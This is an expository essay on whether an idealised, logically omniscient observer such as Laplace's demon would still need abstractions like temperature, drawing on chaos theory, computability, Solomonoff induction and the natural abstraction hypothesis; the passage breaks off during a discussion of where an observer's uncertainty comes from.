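# Would a Logically Omniscient Observer Need Abstractions?

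## What the question asks and the observers it imagines

One way to describe a cup of hot water cooling on a table is to give its temperature. If the water starts at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, its temperature after a time $t$ is roughly $20 + 60e^{-kt}$, where the constant $k$ depends on the cup and the air around it. If the gap to room temperature halves every thirty minutes, the water will be at 50 °C after half an hour and 35 °C after an hour. The starting temperature, the room temperature and the halving time are the only three numbers needed to work this out.

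The other description lists the molecules. A cup holds about $10^{25}$ of them. Even if one treats each molecule as a point, with three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, the list contains $6 \times 10^{25}$ numbers for a single instant, and the cup, the air and the table need their own lists. From these lists and the laws of motion, one could in principle work out where every molecule will be in an hour, and also the temperature.

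People speak of temperature because they cannot measure the long list, store it or calculate with it. Similarly, they speak of trees rather than cells, and of passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop on the way to promotion) rather than every line of play that might follow. Would an observer who can calculate without effort still have a reason to do this? The answer depends on which other powers the observer has and on what "need" means.

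### Summaries, programs and tables

The *microstate* of a system is its complete detailed state, such as the position and velocity of every particle in the cup. A *macrovariable* is a quantity that the microstate determines but that takes the same value for many different microstates. Temperature is a macrovariable. Swapping the velocities of two water molecules changes the microstate but not the temperature. An *abstraction* is a summary that maps many detailed states to one value and that someone uses in place of the details.

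The last part of that definition matters because anyone who has the full list of molecules can calculate the temperature from it. An observer who knows everything therefore already has the temperature. The question is whether such an observer would ever have reason to replace the list with the temperature.

The *description length* of an object is the number of bits in a program that produces it, and the shortest such length is the object's *Kolmogorov complexity*. A very short program can produce a million bits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the record of the tosses. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this measure ignores the time and memory the program uses. It can therefore still distinguish between programs when time and memory are unlimited.

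A *lookup table* is a stored list that gives the answer for each possible input separately. A table of products for every pair of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and takes no arithmetic to use, whereas the multiplication method taught in school fits on a page but takes some work each time. Aaronson describes a much larger table, which lists every possible history of a conversation up to $10^{20}$ bits long and, next to each history, what a particular person would say next. This table could not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, so computability theory does not rule it out. A machine that used it would reply exactly as the person does without working anything out.

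### Knowing the facts and knowing what follows from them

*Logical omniscience* is the power to know every logical and mathematical consequence of what one knows, without using any time or memory. By the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent is logically omniscient if, whenever it knows all the statements in a set, it also knows every statement that follows from them. Philosophers mostly regard this as a problem, because in the usual formal models of knowledge everybody has this power, and real people plainly lack it. A person can know the rules of chess, to take Aaronson's example, without knowing whether White has a forced win. In this report, the observer has the power by stipulation.

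*Empirical omniscience* is knowing the complete actual state of the world. It is easy to imagine an observer with only this power or only logical omniscience. A logically omniscient prisoner in a windowless cell knows whether White can force a win at chess, but not whether it is raining. Someone who has the whole list of molecules in the cup but cannot do arithmetic knows where every molecule is now, but cannot work out where any of them will be a second later.

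*Unbounded computing*, the ability to run any program for any finite time, is weaker than logical omniscience because some questions cannot be settled by any program. Aaronson retells an observation from a 1956 letter by Kurt Gödel that a machine can always find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most $n$ bits by checking all $2^n$ candidates. For $n = 1000$, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the machine finished, but an observer with unbounded computing can wait. There is no such guarantee when the proof can be any length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can sort every statement into provable, disprovable and undecidable. The search will reach a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever, and an observer who has only unbounded computing may never learn which case it is in.

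Unbounded computing is enough for perfect chess, because play on an ordinary board is a finite problem. Aaronson uses an illustrative figure of $10^{60}$ steps. Some ideals of prediction require more than unbounded computing.

### Three observers

The oldest of the three idealised observers comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795. Laplace imagined an intelligence that at one instant knows every force in nature and the situation of everything in it, and that is vast enough "to submit this data to analysis". For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace already treated having the data and being able to analyse it as separate requirements, both of which the demon meets.

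Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a method for making predictions from incomplete data. Given a string of zeros and ones, it assigns a probability to the next bit by taking a weighted average of the forecasts of every computable hypothesis about where the string comes from. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, and a hypothesis gains weight as its forecasts succeed. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) states the preference for simplicity in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, describing a starting probability that is higher for strings with shorter programs.

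No program can carry out the recipe. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose some program could eventually learn to predict every computable sequence. A second program could run this predictor on the bits so far, choose a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half, and repeat without end. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program produces it, but the predictor never learns to predict it. So no program can compute a predictor that learns every computable sequence, and unbounded computing is not enough for Solomonoff induction.

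Leonid Levin later made the recipe rigorous. In his version, the starting probability of a string is *semi-computable*, which means that some program gets steadily closer to the right value but may never finish (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*).

The third observer is a chess player who owns an endgame tablebase and does no thinking. A tablebase is a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with a given set of pieces. For a won position, it typically also gives a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate or to the next capture or promotion that keeps the win. Another program computed these entries beforehand by working backwards from checkmate. The player looks up each position that a legal move would lead to and picks the move with the best entry. Turning a position into an address in the file takes some arithmetic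 but no chess analysis.

Of the three, only the tablebase exists. In *Op1*, the chess site Lichess puts the number of legal seven-piece positions at about $4.2 \times 10^{14}$, and complete tables for them are in everyday use. There are nearly a hundred times as many eight-piece positions. Lichess now offers 63 tebibytes of tables covering a small but practically important share of those, and describes the full set as "not on the horizon".

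| Observer | Information about the state | Computing | Storage | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's demon | Everything, at one instant, plus the laws of nature | Any calculation, free | The state and the laws | Give the state at any other time |
| Solomonoff induction | The bits observed so far | More than any program can do | The bits so far and a weight for each hypothesis | Give a probability for the next bit |
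| Player with a tablebase | The whole board | Finding the right entry | An exact result for every position covered | Choose a move that keeps the best possible result |

The observers in these rows differ in what they know, how much they calculate and what they have to do, though popular talk of an "all-knowing" observer tends to treat them as the same. The demon and the tablebase player both see the complete state, but the demon calculates everything, while the player looks up its moves instead of calculating them. Solomonoff induction has more computing power than any machine could have, but it may still be badly wrong about the next bit because it has seen only forty. The demon has to produce all the details, while the tablebase player works towards a goal that the rules of chess already define.

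### Three senses of need

An observer has a *need for accuracy* if its predictions would be worse without the abstraction. For example, someone who does not know the laws of motion and wants to learn about cooling from experience has to treat some cups of water as alike. No two cups have ever been in the same microstate, so if the learner treated each microstate as a separate case, no case would ever repeat and the learner could infer nothing from past cases.

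An observer has a *need for economy* if it would run out of time, memory or bandwidth without the abstraction. Humans have this need when dealing with the $6 \times 10^{25}$ numbers. It is the need that unlimited computing most obviously removes, though storage and communication might still limit an observer whose only advantage is speed.

An observer has a *need for specification* if it could not state its goal or its question without the abstraction. Suppose someone asks the demon when the water will be cool enough to drink. The demon can trace every molecule, but the request is about a property that an enormous number of microstates share. The demon cannot look for that property until somebody says which microstates count as cool enough, and more calculation would not settle that.

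The same observer can need abstractions in one sense but not in another. The demon doesn't need temperature to save effort, but it does need some equivalent of temperature to understand the question about drinking. Much of the disagreement about whether abstraction is dispensable comes from people using "need" in different senses.

### Are the summaries in the world or in the budget?

On one view, some summaries are features of the world that any capable observer would find. The best-known recent statement of this view is the *natural abstraction hypothesis* of AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He proposes that, for most physical systems, everything about the system that matters "far away" fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. He also proposes that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that a wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive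 at approximately the same ones.

"Far away" can mean distant in space or in another part of a larger system. For example, to predict how a gas will affect the engine around it, one needs its temperature, pressure and volume but hardly anything about individual molecules. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, cites the success of science as a reason to take the idea seriously. Billions of variables could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a slope, yet an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen gets the same speed every time. Wentworth says experiments are needed to test whether small summaries exist and whether they match human concepts, but he hopes to find theorems showing that different minds converge on them.

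Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have since supplied some of the mathematics. *Natural Latents* proves conditions under which one observer's concepts must be recoverable from another's, with the temperature of a gas as a standard example. The paper also points to how children learn language. A baby picks up a new word from a handful of examples, so it must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before it hears the word. This is good evidence that humans form similar concepts, but weaker evidence about observers in general, since babies and their parents have much the same brains, eyes and interests.

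Alfred Harwood makes roughly this complaint in *Abstractions are not Natural*, arguing that when two systems share abstractions, the cause is almost entirely a similarity between the systems. If one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. Harwood sees abstractions as efficient descriptions, useful "when computational power is limited", and thinks a system that could model every detail perfectly could do without them. Harwood illustrates this with a small game in which a program can either list every pixel separately or group the pixels into halves.

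Wentworth replied in the comments that humans cannot see infrared or radio waves either, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Wentworth also wanted the hypothesis to cover systems with different goals and constraints, as long as those goals and constraints reward general-purpose ability. A failure to converge in such cases would count against the hypothesis.

The two are close, though, on the point that matters most here. Harwood asked whether modelling the world without natural abstractions is impossible or merely impractical. Wentworth answered that it is possible but would take far more resources. A system would need exponentially more computing to simulate everything down to the quantum level, or might need enormous amounts of data, or both. When pressed further, Wentworth said that low-level reasoning is correct but inefficient, that reasoning with an abstraction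 that does not fit the world gives wrong predictions, and that reasoning that is both correct and efficient uses natural abstractions.

These remarks from a comment thread are unproven but a useful starting point. If computation took no resources, low-level reasoning would be effortless as well as correct. The argument for natural abstractions then seems not to apply to an observer like Laplace's demon, at least insofar as it rests on saving computation.

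However, an observer with unlimited computing power might still need abstractions for two reasons. The first is accuracy. By Wentworth's account, doing without abstractions takes data as well as computing power, and an observer who has seen only a little of the world may not have enough data. The second is specification. Harwood remarked in the same thread that an agent whose aim is to maximise the number of trees has a use for the concept of a tree. It would need the concept to specify its aim, however much computing power it had.

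One can also accept much of both views. Harwood allows that the world might contain an objective set of abstractions that not every agent comes to use, much as general relativity can be the right account of gravity for creatures who never learn it. Temperature could then be a real feature of the water for the demon to find, and the demon could still predict every molecule without using it.

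## Laplace's demon: prediction from complete knowledge

Laplace introduced the demon in the second chapter of a book about probability. In the 1902 English translation, he writes that this intelligence could describe every motion with a single formula, from the largest bodies down to "the lightest atom", and that human astronomy gives only "a feeble idea" of such an intelligence. His example of astronomical prediction is a comet that terrified Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley recognised it in the records for 1531, 1607 and 1682 and announced that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759. Laplace counts this prediction as a success.

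Within two pages, Laplace turns to human ignorance. He holds that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and the only difference is that people don't know enough to work it out, so they need probability. Suppose that one of three urns, A, B and C, contains only black balls and the other two contain only white ones, but nobody knows which is which. The probability of drawing a black ball from C is one third. It rises to one half if someone learns that A holds white balls, and to one if they learn that B does too, although the contents of C haven't changed.

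A later chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* recommends that people studying nature repeat an observation many times, so that the disturbing influences cancel and the average comes close to the truth. Observers who lack the demon's complete knowledge use this average in place of the full list of readings, which makes it an abstraction.

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), calls the demon a straw man and takes the need for probability to be Laplace's real point. The chapter does lead to that point, but "straw man" seems too strong, because Laplace argues for determinism in earnest, from the principle that nothing happens without a cause. Maudlin (2025), in *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory*, notes that Ruđer Bošković had described much the same mind half a century earlier, and that both men were making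 a point about the equations of Newtonian mechanics, namely that the laws and the state at one time fix the state at every other time. Neither was asking which concepts such a mind would use.

### The calculation, step by step

Suppose the world consists of $N$ particles that obey Newton's laws. The demon starts with the exact position $q_i$ and velocity $v_i$ of every particle at one instant. It also knows each particle's mass $m_i$ and a rule that gives the force $F_i$ on each particle from the positions of them all. Newton's laws then say

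$$\frac{dq_i}{dt} = v_i, \qquad m_i\frac{dv_i}{dt} = F_i(q_1, \dots, q_N).$$

The demon works out every force from the positions, then divides each force by the particle's mass to get its acceleration. The velocities and accelerations determine each particle's position and velocity an instant later, and the new positions give new forces. A computer simulation does this in small steps and picks up a small error at each one, but the demon solves the equations exactly. If $x_0$ is the complete starting state, the state after time $t$ is $x_t = \phi_t(x_0)$, where $\phi_t$ means "let the laws run for a time $t$". A negative $t$ gives a past state.

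To follow the cup of cooling water for half an hour, the demon has to include in its calculation the air, the table and anything else that could affect the water in that time. The equations contain only positions, velocities, masses and forces. Temperature doesn't appear in them, and the demon never has to know that some of the particles make up a cup.

The laws themselves are not abstractions in the sense of merging detailed states, even though one short law covers endless cases. $\phi_t$ maps each detailed state to another detailed state, and as long as the equations have a single solution, it never maps two states to the same one, so the demon can run it backwards. General laws may not even be necessary, because a demon with a complete record of everything that ever happens could look up the future. In *On the calculating power of Laplace’s demon (Part I)*, the computer scientist John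 Longley (2006) recalls Bertrand Russell's observation that such a record counts as a theory if a theory can be as complicated as one likes.

Wentworth agrees that this kind of calculation doesn't need summaries. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth explains that a concept such as "tree" keeps only the information that matters far away, which lets a system make predictions about distant things without passing huge amounts of information around. A low-level physics model needs no abstractions because it constantly passes that much information around, which is far beyond the capacity of real systems.

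Wentworth's explanation of why the details don't matter far away also doesn't apply to the demon. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree do affect the air around it, but for an observer across the field, the motion of all the air molecules in between drowns out the effect. Similarly, a butterfly may alter the course of a hurricane, but knowing about that butterfly doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know what all the others are doing. In both examples, the noise consists of things the observer hasn't observed. The demon has no such noise because it knows the state of everything.

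Relying on a summary could make the demon's predictions worse. Suppose a gas in an isolated box has just spread out from one corner. In a second box, every molecule has the same position as its counterpart in the first but exactly the opposite velocity. The two gases have the same temperature, density and pressure. Over the next few minutes, the first gas stays spread out, while the second reverses the first's expansion and gathers in the corner. Someone who knew only these macrovariables would make the same prediction for both boxes and get the second one wrong.

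### Temperature on request

The demon can still answer questions about temperature. *Software in the natural world* (2024) defines a coarse-grained description of a variable $X$ as any variable $Z$ for which there is a fixed rule $g$ with $Z = g(X)$. If one treats the water as $N$ identical point molecules of mass $m$, with no overall motion, the rule for temperature is

$$T = g(x) = \frac{m}{3Nk_B}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |v_i|^2,$$

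where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts energy into degrees. The demon squares each molecule's speed, adds up the squares and multiplies by a constant. *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) compares the microstate to a street address and a macrovariable to a zip code, which many homes share.

To predict how warm the water will be in half an hour, the demon calculates the microstate $x_t$ and then applies $g$. A person works in the other order, measuring the temperature now and then putting it into the cooling formula. When the two answers differ, the demon's is correct. If somebody opens a window after ten minutes, the constant in the person's formula will be wrong from then on, whereas the demon worked out at the start that the window would open.

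The person's method works only because temperature roughly follows a rule of its own. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) treats this as a condition for intelligence: there must be a map from microstates to macrostates under which the macrostates evolve in a stable, self-contained way, or no predictor smaller than the universe could succeed. The demon would predict the microstate, and therefore every macrovariable, just as well even in a world where no macrovariable followed any rule.

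Maudlin describes the restriction to large bodies as "trivial for the demons but a godsend for real human scientists". It helps people partly because they can't carry out the microscopic calculation, and partly because they have to test their theories. They can observe and agree on whether a cannonball and a musket ball hit the ground together, but not on where a single atom went. Laplace's demon has no theory to test, because Laplace gives it the laws.

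The demon can therefore compute any macrovariable it can define, although a rule $g$ for "tree" would be far harder to write down than the one for temperature. Using a macrovariable instead of the microstate would not improve its predictions.

### Chaos, chance and colliding balls

There are many reasons to doubt that such a demon could exist, but they matter here only if they would give the demon a reason to use summaries.

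Chaos is probably the most familiar obstacle to prediction. In a chaotic system, a small error $\delta_0$ in the starting state grows roughly as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where the positive number $\lambda$ (the Lyapunov exponent) measures how fast nearby states separate. Vastola (2020) points out in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* that a demon with even slightly imprecise knowledge would see clearly only into the near future and the recent past. Weather forecasts seem to hit such a limit after a few weeks. But Laplace's demon knows the state exactly, so $\delta_0$ is zero and the error stays zero. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) similarly distinguishes predictability in principle, which follows from determinism, from predictability in practice, which doesn't. Chaos does limit what an observer with imprecise measurements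 can predict, but such an observer lacks empirical omniscience.

A more awkward problem is that classical laws sometimes don't determine what happens next. *Causality, determinism and predictability* (2026) mentions sharp edges and singular scatterers as places where prediction fails. Longley's *On the calculating power of Laplace's demon* gives the example of three elastic billiard balls that collide at exactly the same instant, after which classical theory doesn't determine how they move apart.

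Total momentum and total energy are the same in every outcome the laws allow, so the demon can be sure of these totals even though it can't be sure how any one ball will move. A summary that gives only the totals picks out what is certain, but the demon could learn the same thing by listing all the permitted outcomes and seeing that they agree on the totals.

In quantum theory, the demon has to know the exact wave function instead of the classical state. If the wave function always obeys the Schrödinger equation, the demon can use it to calculate the exact wave function at a later time. If measurement outcomes are truly random, the demon can calculate their exact probabilities, and no summary of the same state could improve those predictions.

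### Infinitely many digits

In classical physics, a particle's position is a real number, which usually has infinitely many digits. Longley therefore distinguishes the claim that each state has only one possible future from the claim that some procedure can work out that future. Whether a procedure can do this depends on how the demon gets the state and what operations it can perform on it.

For a finite number of particles obeying ordinary differential equations, such as planets under gravity, Longley sees little difficulty in prediction as long as nothing like the three-ball collision occurs. To predict the outcome to within any chosen error $\varepsilon$, the demon needs to know the starting state only to within some smaller error $\delta$. It can think of itself as having an endless series of ever finer measuring devices, one of which is always fine enough, although chaos requires a finer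 one.

Yes-or-no questions are harder for this version of the demon. Suppose it has to determine whether some quantity is greater than ½ before it does anything else. If the quantity is 0.5000001, a precise enough measurement will answer the question, but if it is exactly ½, the demon will go on measuring forever. Longley's solution is a "parallel conditional", which in effect lets the demon work on both branches of its program while it waits. A summary can raise the same problem. For a demon that reads digits one at a time, "Is the water cooler than 50 °C?" can be a harder question than "What is its temperature, to within a billionth of a degree?" A logically omniscient demon doesn't have this problem, because it can take in all the digits at once.

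Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a starting wave that a program can compute to any accuracy, but whose height at one particular point and later time no program can compute. Longley explains that the result depends on what counts as knowing the wave. In their example, a program can compute the starting wave's height everywhere but not its slope. Measuring accuracy by the energy in the error, which takes account of slope, makes the later wave computable from the earlier one. Even in Pour-El and Richards's example, the later height follows from the starting wave, so a logically omniscient demon would know it.

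Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, prove that the problem can arise without fields. For any computer program, they construct a flat table with fixed walls on which the path of a single ball carries out the program. The ball's position encodes the contents of the computer's memory. Parabolic walls shift the encoded symbols, and walls with an oscillating profile read and change them. Whether the ball ever reaches a certain region then depends on whether the program ever stops, and Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Nobody could build the tables, because the walls need infinitely many tiny ripples. The result doesn't depend on chaos, and it holds even if the starting position is exact.

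A demon with unbounded computing power could follow the ball up to any given time, which is all Laplace asked of it, but it might never find out that the ball will never arrive. A summary can sometimes settle such questions when simulation cannot. Suppose a ball starts from rest one metre up the side of a frictionless bowl two metres deep. Simulation shows only that the ball has not escaped yet, but conservation of energy proves in one line that it never will. This is still a need for economy, but an extreme one, because the simulation would never finish. No such shortcut can work on all of Miranda and Ramos's tables, because it would amount to the algorithm they rule out. A logically omniscient demon doesn't need the shortcut, because it already knows which balls never arrive.

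Longley's 2006 paper warns that the image of a demon makes it easy to assume infinite powers, which some schools of mathematics reject as meaningless. *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (2025) describes systems for which whether they are deterministic depends on the axioms of set theory. These are reasons to be careful about what "any calculation" means, but they don't show that the demon would have a use for temperature.

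### A demon inside the world

So far we have assumed that the demon is outside the universe it predicts. If it is part of that universe, it must also predict its own thoughts. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, argues that this makes Laplace wrong, in a limited sense, even about a classical universe without chaos.

To prove this, let $V'$ be the set of states the universe could be in at noon if the demon is thinking "yes" at eleven. Suppose that at ten o'clock somebody asks the demon whether the universe will be *outside* $V'$ at noon, and it has to settle on an answer by eleven. If the demon is thinking "yes" at eleven, the universe will be inside $V'$ at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it is thinking "no", the universe will be outside $V'$, so that answer is wrong too.

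*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) calls this the first demon theorem. It holds even in a finite universe, and even for a demon that can compute things no program can. Adding a second demon to answer the question the first can't doesn't help, because one can ask the same kind of question about the two demons combined. A second theorem says that two independent demons can't both be reliable about each other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice has to say whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong.

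Abstraction doesn't remove these limits. The demon can't predict its own answer, even though that answer is a single bit, about as coarse a description of the universe as there can be. Wolpert's theorems show that no demon inside the universe can do everything Laplace described, but they don't show that summaries would help it.

Storage is different. Maudlin mentions logical objections to the idea that part of the universe could contain a complete description of the whole. A simple version works by counting. If the universe has $n$ bits of state and the demon's memory has only $m$ of them, $2^n$ universe states have to share $2^m$ memory states. If just 100 bits are left out of memory, each memory state has to stand for about $10^{30}$ universe states on average, so the demon's memory can hold only a summary of the universe.

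The counting argument doesn't show that the summary has to be anything like temperature. The demon could keep a perfect record of one galaxy and nothing about the others. The argument also assumes a finite number of bits. In a strictly classical universe, the infinitely many digits of one particle's position could in principle encode the positions of all the other particles, though it is hard to see how the demon would set those digits.

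### The demon as a scientist

Vastola's essay combines these limits. Using estimates by the physicist Seth Lloyd, Vastola notes that any physical system of finite size has limited memory and speed, and that simulating the universe since the big bang would take about $10^{120}$ operations on $10^{120}$ bits. A prediction is useless if it takes longer than waiting for the event. A demon made of matter would also have to measure the world, with finite precision. Starting from Earth, it would need more than four years to measure anything in Alpha Centauri directly.

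Vastola then imagines a replacement with as much computing power as physics allows. It would know all of current science and mathematics, run experiments and simulations, and revise its beliefs as results came in. For each question, it would build a model just good enough to answer it with the required accuracy. It would have to think in terms of things like people and chairs, and Vastola concludes that it would work much as scientists do.

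This is convincing for a physical demon, but the conclusion depends on limits that Laplace's demon doesn't have. It has unlimited computing and memory, so it doesn't need abstractions for economy, and it knows the exact state, so it doesn't need them for accuracy. But Vastola also requires that the person who asked the question be able to understand the answer and get it before they die, and that condition would still apply. Even a demon that knew the whole wave function of the universe couldn't report it within a human lifetime without compressing it. Making the demon more powerful wouldn't change this, because the limit is in the listener. Vastola also thinks that modelling every atom in a falling ball adds nothing to anyone's understanding of the fall, which is a claim about explanation rather than prediction.

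## Unlimited computing with imperfect measurements

Laplace's demon knows the starting state exactly. Suppose it instead had to measure that state with an imperfect instrument, but still had unlimited computing power. In a chaotic system, the measurement error would limit its detailed forecasts to the near future.

### Fifty binary digits

The *doubling map* is about the simplest chaotic system there is. Its state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, which doubles at each step and loses its whole-number part if it reaches 1:

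$$x \to \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 2x - 1 & \text{if } x \ge \tfrac{1}{2}. \end{cases}$$

Gisin (2018), in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, writes the state in binary, which makes the map easy to follow. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, and the digit that crosses the point drops off:

$$0.b_1b_2b_3b_4\ldots \to 0.b_2b_3b_4\ldots$$

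After $n$ steps, the state is therefore $0.b_{n+1}b_{n+2}b_{n+3}\ldots$

Suppose an observer measures four digits and finds 0.1011. The state then lies between 0.6875 and 0.75. One step later it lies between 0.375 and 0.5, then between 0.75 and 1, then between 0.5 and 1. After four steps it could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The first ten digits of the state after $n$ steps are digits $n+1$ to $n+10$ of the initial state, so an observer who knows the first $k$ digits can predict all ten up to step $k - 10$. With $k = 50$, this is step 40. At step 41 the observer knows nine of the ten digits, at step 49 it knows one, and from step 50 onwards it knows none.

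Fifty binary digits would locate a point on a one-metre line to within roughly the radius of a proton. A fifty-first digit would halve the error and add only one more step. To get from 40 steps to 80, the observer would need 90 digits, which means an error about a trillion times smaller.

More computing doesn't help, because there is hardly anything to compute. The observer could run the map from every starting point that fits its fifty digits, but after fifty steps the results cover the whole interval evenly. In Gisin's illustration, a state in the lower half means rain and a state in the upper half means sun, and next week's weather might depend on the billionth digit. An observer with fifty digits can only give rain a probability of one half. (This assumes that the known digits give no clue to the later ones, which is false if the digits follow a pattern.)

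The same thing happens on a pinball table. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* estimates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. At that rate, measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

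### The velocity of particle 57

In the doubling map, none of the observer's measurements are useful after fifty steps. But the total energy of a gas in a sealed, insulated box stays the same, so a measurement of it still helps later.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses such a gas to compare a superintelligent observer with an omniscient one. The particles obey classical mechanics, each has a number, and the task is to predict the velocity of particle 57 after a long time. An observer who knows the starting state precisely enough, and can simulate every collision, will get the right answer. An observer well short of that can probably do no better than the *Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution*, which gives a probability for each velocity:

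$$f(v) = \left(\frac{m}{2\pi k_B T}\right)^{3/2} \exp\left(-\frac{m|v|^2}{2k_B T}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the particle's velocity, $|v|$ its speed, $m$ its mass and $k_B$ Boltzmann's constant. The function $f(v)$ is a probability density, so multiplying it by a small volume of velocities around $v$ gives the probability that the particle's velocity lies in that volume. The temperature $T$ follows from the average kinetic energy per particle, $\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2}k_B T$. If the observer knows the particle's mass, the average energy therefore fixes the whole distribution. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those with that average energy, so using it adds no other assumptions about the particle.

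Nitrogen molecules at 300 K (27 °C) have an average speed of about 475 metres per second. Roughly 1% are slower than 100 metres per second, and another 1% are faster than 1,000. The observer can therefore be about 98% sure that particle 57's speed is between these values, but every direction is equally likely.

Someone learning physics from scratch would make better and better forecasts until they reached this distribution. Soares argues that a long plateau follows, on which more intelligence doesn't help. A slightly cleverer physicist would not discover a second quantity like energy that narrowed the forecast a little further. The next improvement comes only with near-perfect knowledge and a full simulation.

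A rough calculation shows how long the plateau is. A molecule in ordinary air has several billion collisions a second, and each one multiplies a small error in its direction by a few hundred, which uses up about eight binary digits of precision. Predicting the molecules' paths for one second would require measuring each molecule to tens of billions of digits. An observer that improved its instruments from fifty digits to five hundred could predict less than ten nanoseconds further ahead.

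Energy escapes this because the collisions don't amplify errors in it. If $x_0$ is the starting state and $\phi_t(x_0)$ the state after time $t$, then

$$E(\phi_t(x_0)) = E(x_0).$$

An observer who measured the gas's energy to within 0.1% still knows it to within 0.1% an hour later, because energy is conserved. Almost by definition, any fact about the starting state that can still be determined from the gas, however much time has passed, is conserved.

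Which facts last depends on the system. The gas's total momentum doesn't last, because the particles exchange momentum with the walls. In a perfectly smooth spherical box, the total angular momentum would last, and the observer would also have to take it into account. If the particles passed through one another without colliding, each would keep its own speed forever, and one early measurement of particle 57 would predict its later speed better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution would.

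The laws are reversible, so the rest of what the observer measured is preserved, but Wentworth explains in *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* that it gets mixed up with digits the observer never measured. Suppose someone flips two coins in secret and reveals only that they landed the same way up. The listener now knows that the coins match but still has no idea whether the first one shows heads. Similarly, the observer's knowledge of the gas ends up as relations between the large-scale state and digits far too small to measure.

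This argument is strongest for a gas that has settled down, but even there Soares expects that somebody could prove a suitable theorem and doesn't offer one. Windows and trees are not conserved at all, and Soares only hopes that people's concepts of them work in a similar, less exact way.

### Precision and computing

Soares's observer must use the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution if it lacks either precision or computing power. Grouping these limits makes sense for a physical machine, but only the lack of precision matters for a logically omniscient observer.

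Suppose an observer knows the exact state of the gas but can't carry out the simulation. It uses the energy because it can't compute anything better, so its need is for economy. With unlimited computing, it would be Laplace's demon and have no use for the distribution. An observer with unlimited computing but a measurement accurate to only fifty digits has a need for accuracy instead, which no amount of computing can remove.

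The two limits are easy to confuse because rounding has the same effect as poor measurement. Computers usually store numbers with 53 binary digits. A program that runs the doubling map on such a number typically reaches zero after about 53 steps and stays there, even if the programmer knew the true starting value to a million digits. More memory would solve this programmer's problem, but it would not help someone who had measured only 53 digits.

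Wentworth gives an example in which the observer has unlimited computing power. A function turns a million input bits into one output bit, and a coin toss determines the output for each possible input. The observer knows the complete function and all but 50 of the input bits. It can check all $2^{50}$ inputs consistent with what it knows, but almost exactly half of them will give a 1, so its probability for a 1 typically differs from one half by about 0.000000015. Nearly all functions with many inputs behave like this, so a quantity such as energy, which a few unknown digits barely affect, is unusual.

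Wentworth concludes that even a superintelligence would measure the gas's energy and make the same predictions as a human scientist. This seems right for the distant future of a gas in equilibrium, as long as the superintelligence has to rely on measurement. It would predict the next few nanoseconds better than the human, and it might know about conserved quantities the human had missed.

In what sense does the logically omniscient observer need energy, though? It could keep its whole measurement, follow every starting state that fits, and arrive at the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution without ever using the word "energy". But the measurement is already an abstraction, because many microstates give the same fifty-digit reading and the observer uses the reading in place of the microstate. And two readings that imply the same energy lead to the same long-range forecast, however much they differ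 otherwise. The observer doesn't have to give energy a name, but its forecast would get worse if it lost track of the energy, and wouldn't if it lost everything else. (Energy is then a sufficient statistic for this forecast.)

### Where the uncertainty comes from

All this assumes that the observer starts out with some uncertainty. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, questioned this assumption in the episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Filan believes that physics is deterministic, and asked Wentworth why anything inside a deterministic world should be uncertain about it.

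Wentworth's first answer was that measuring instruments have limited precision. Someone measuring a billiard ball's position with a ruler can't detect a difference of a nanometre, but after enough collisions, that difference determines where the balls are.

Filan replied that under deterministic quantum mechanics, two different states of the world never turn into the same state, so no information is lost. Wentworth agreed, but said that information is lost in observation, because many states of the balls produce the same observation even if no two of them produce the same future.

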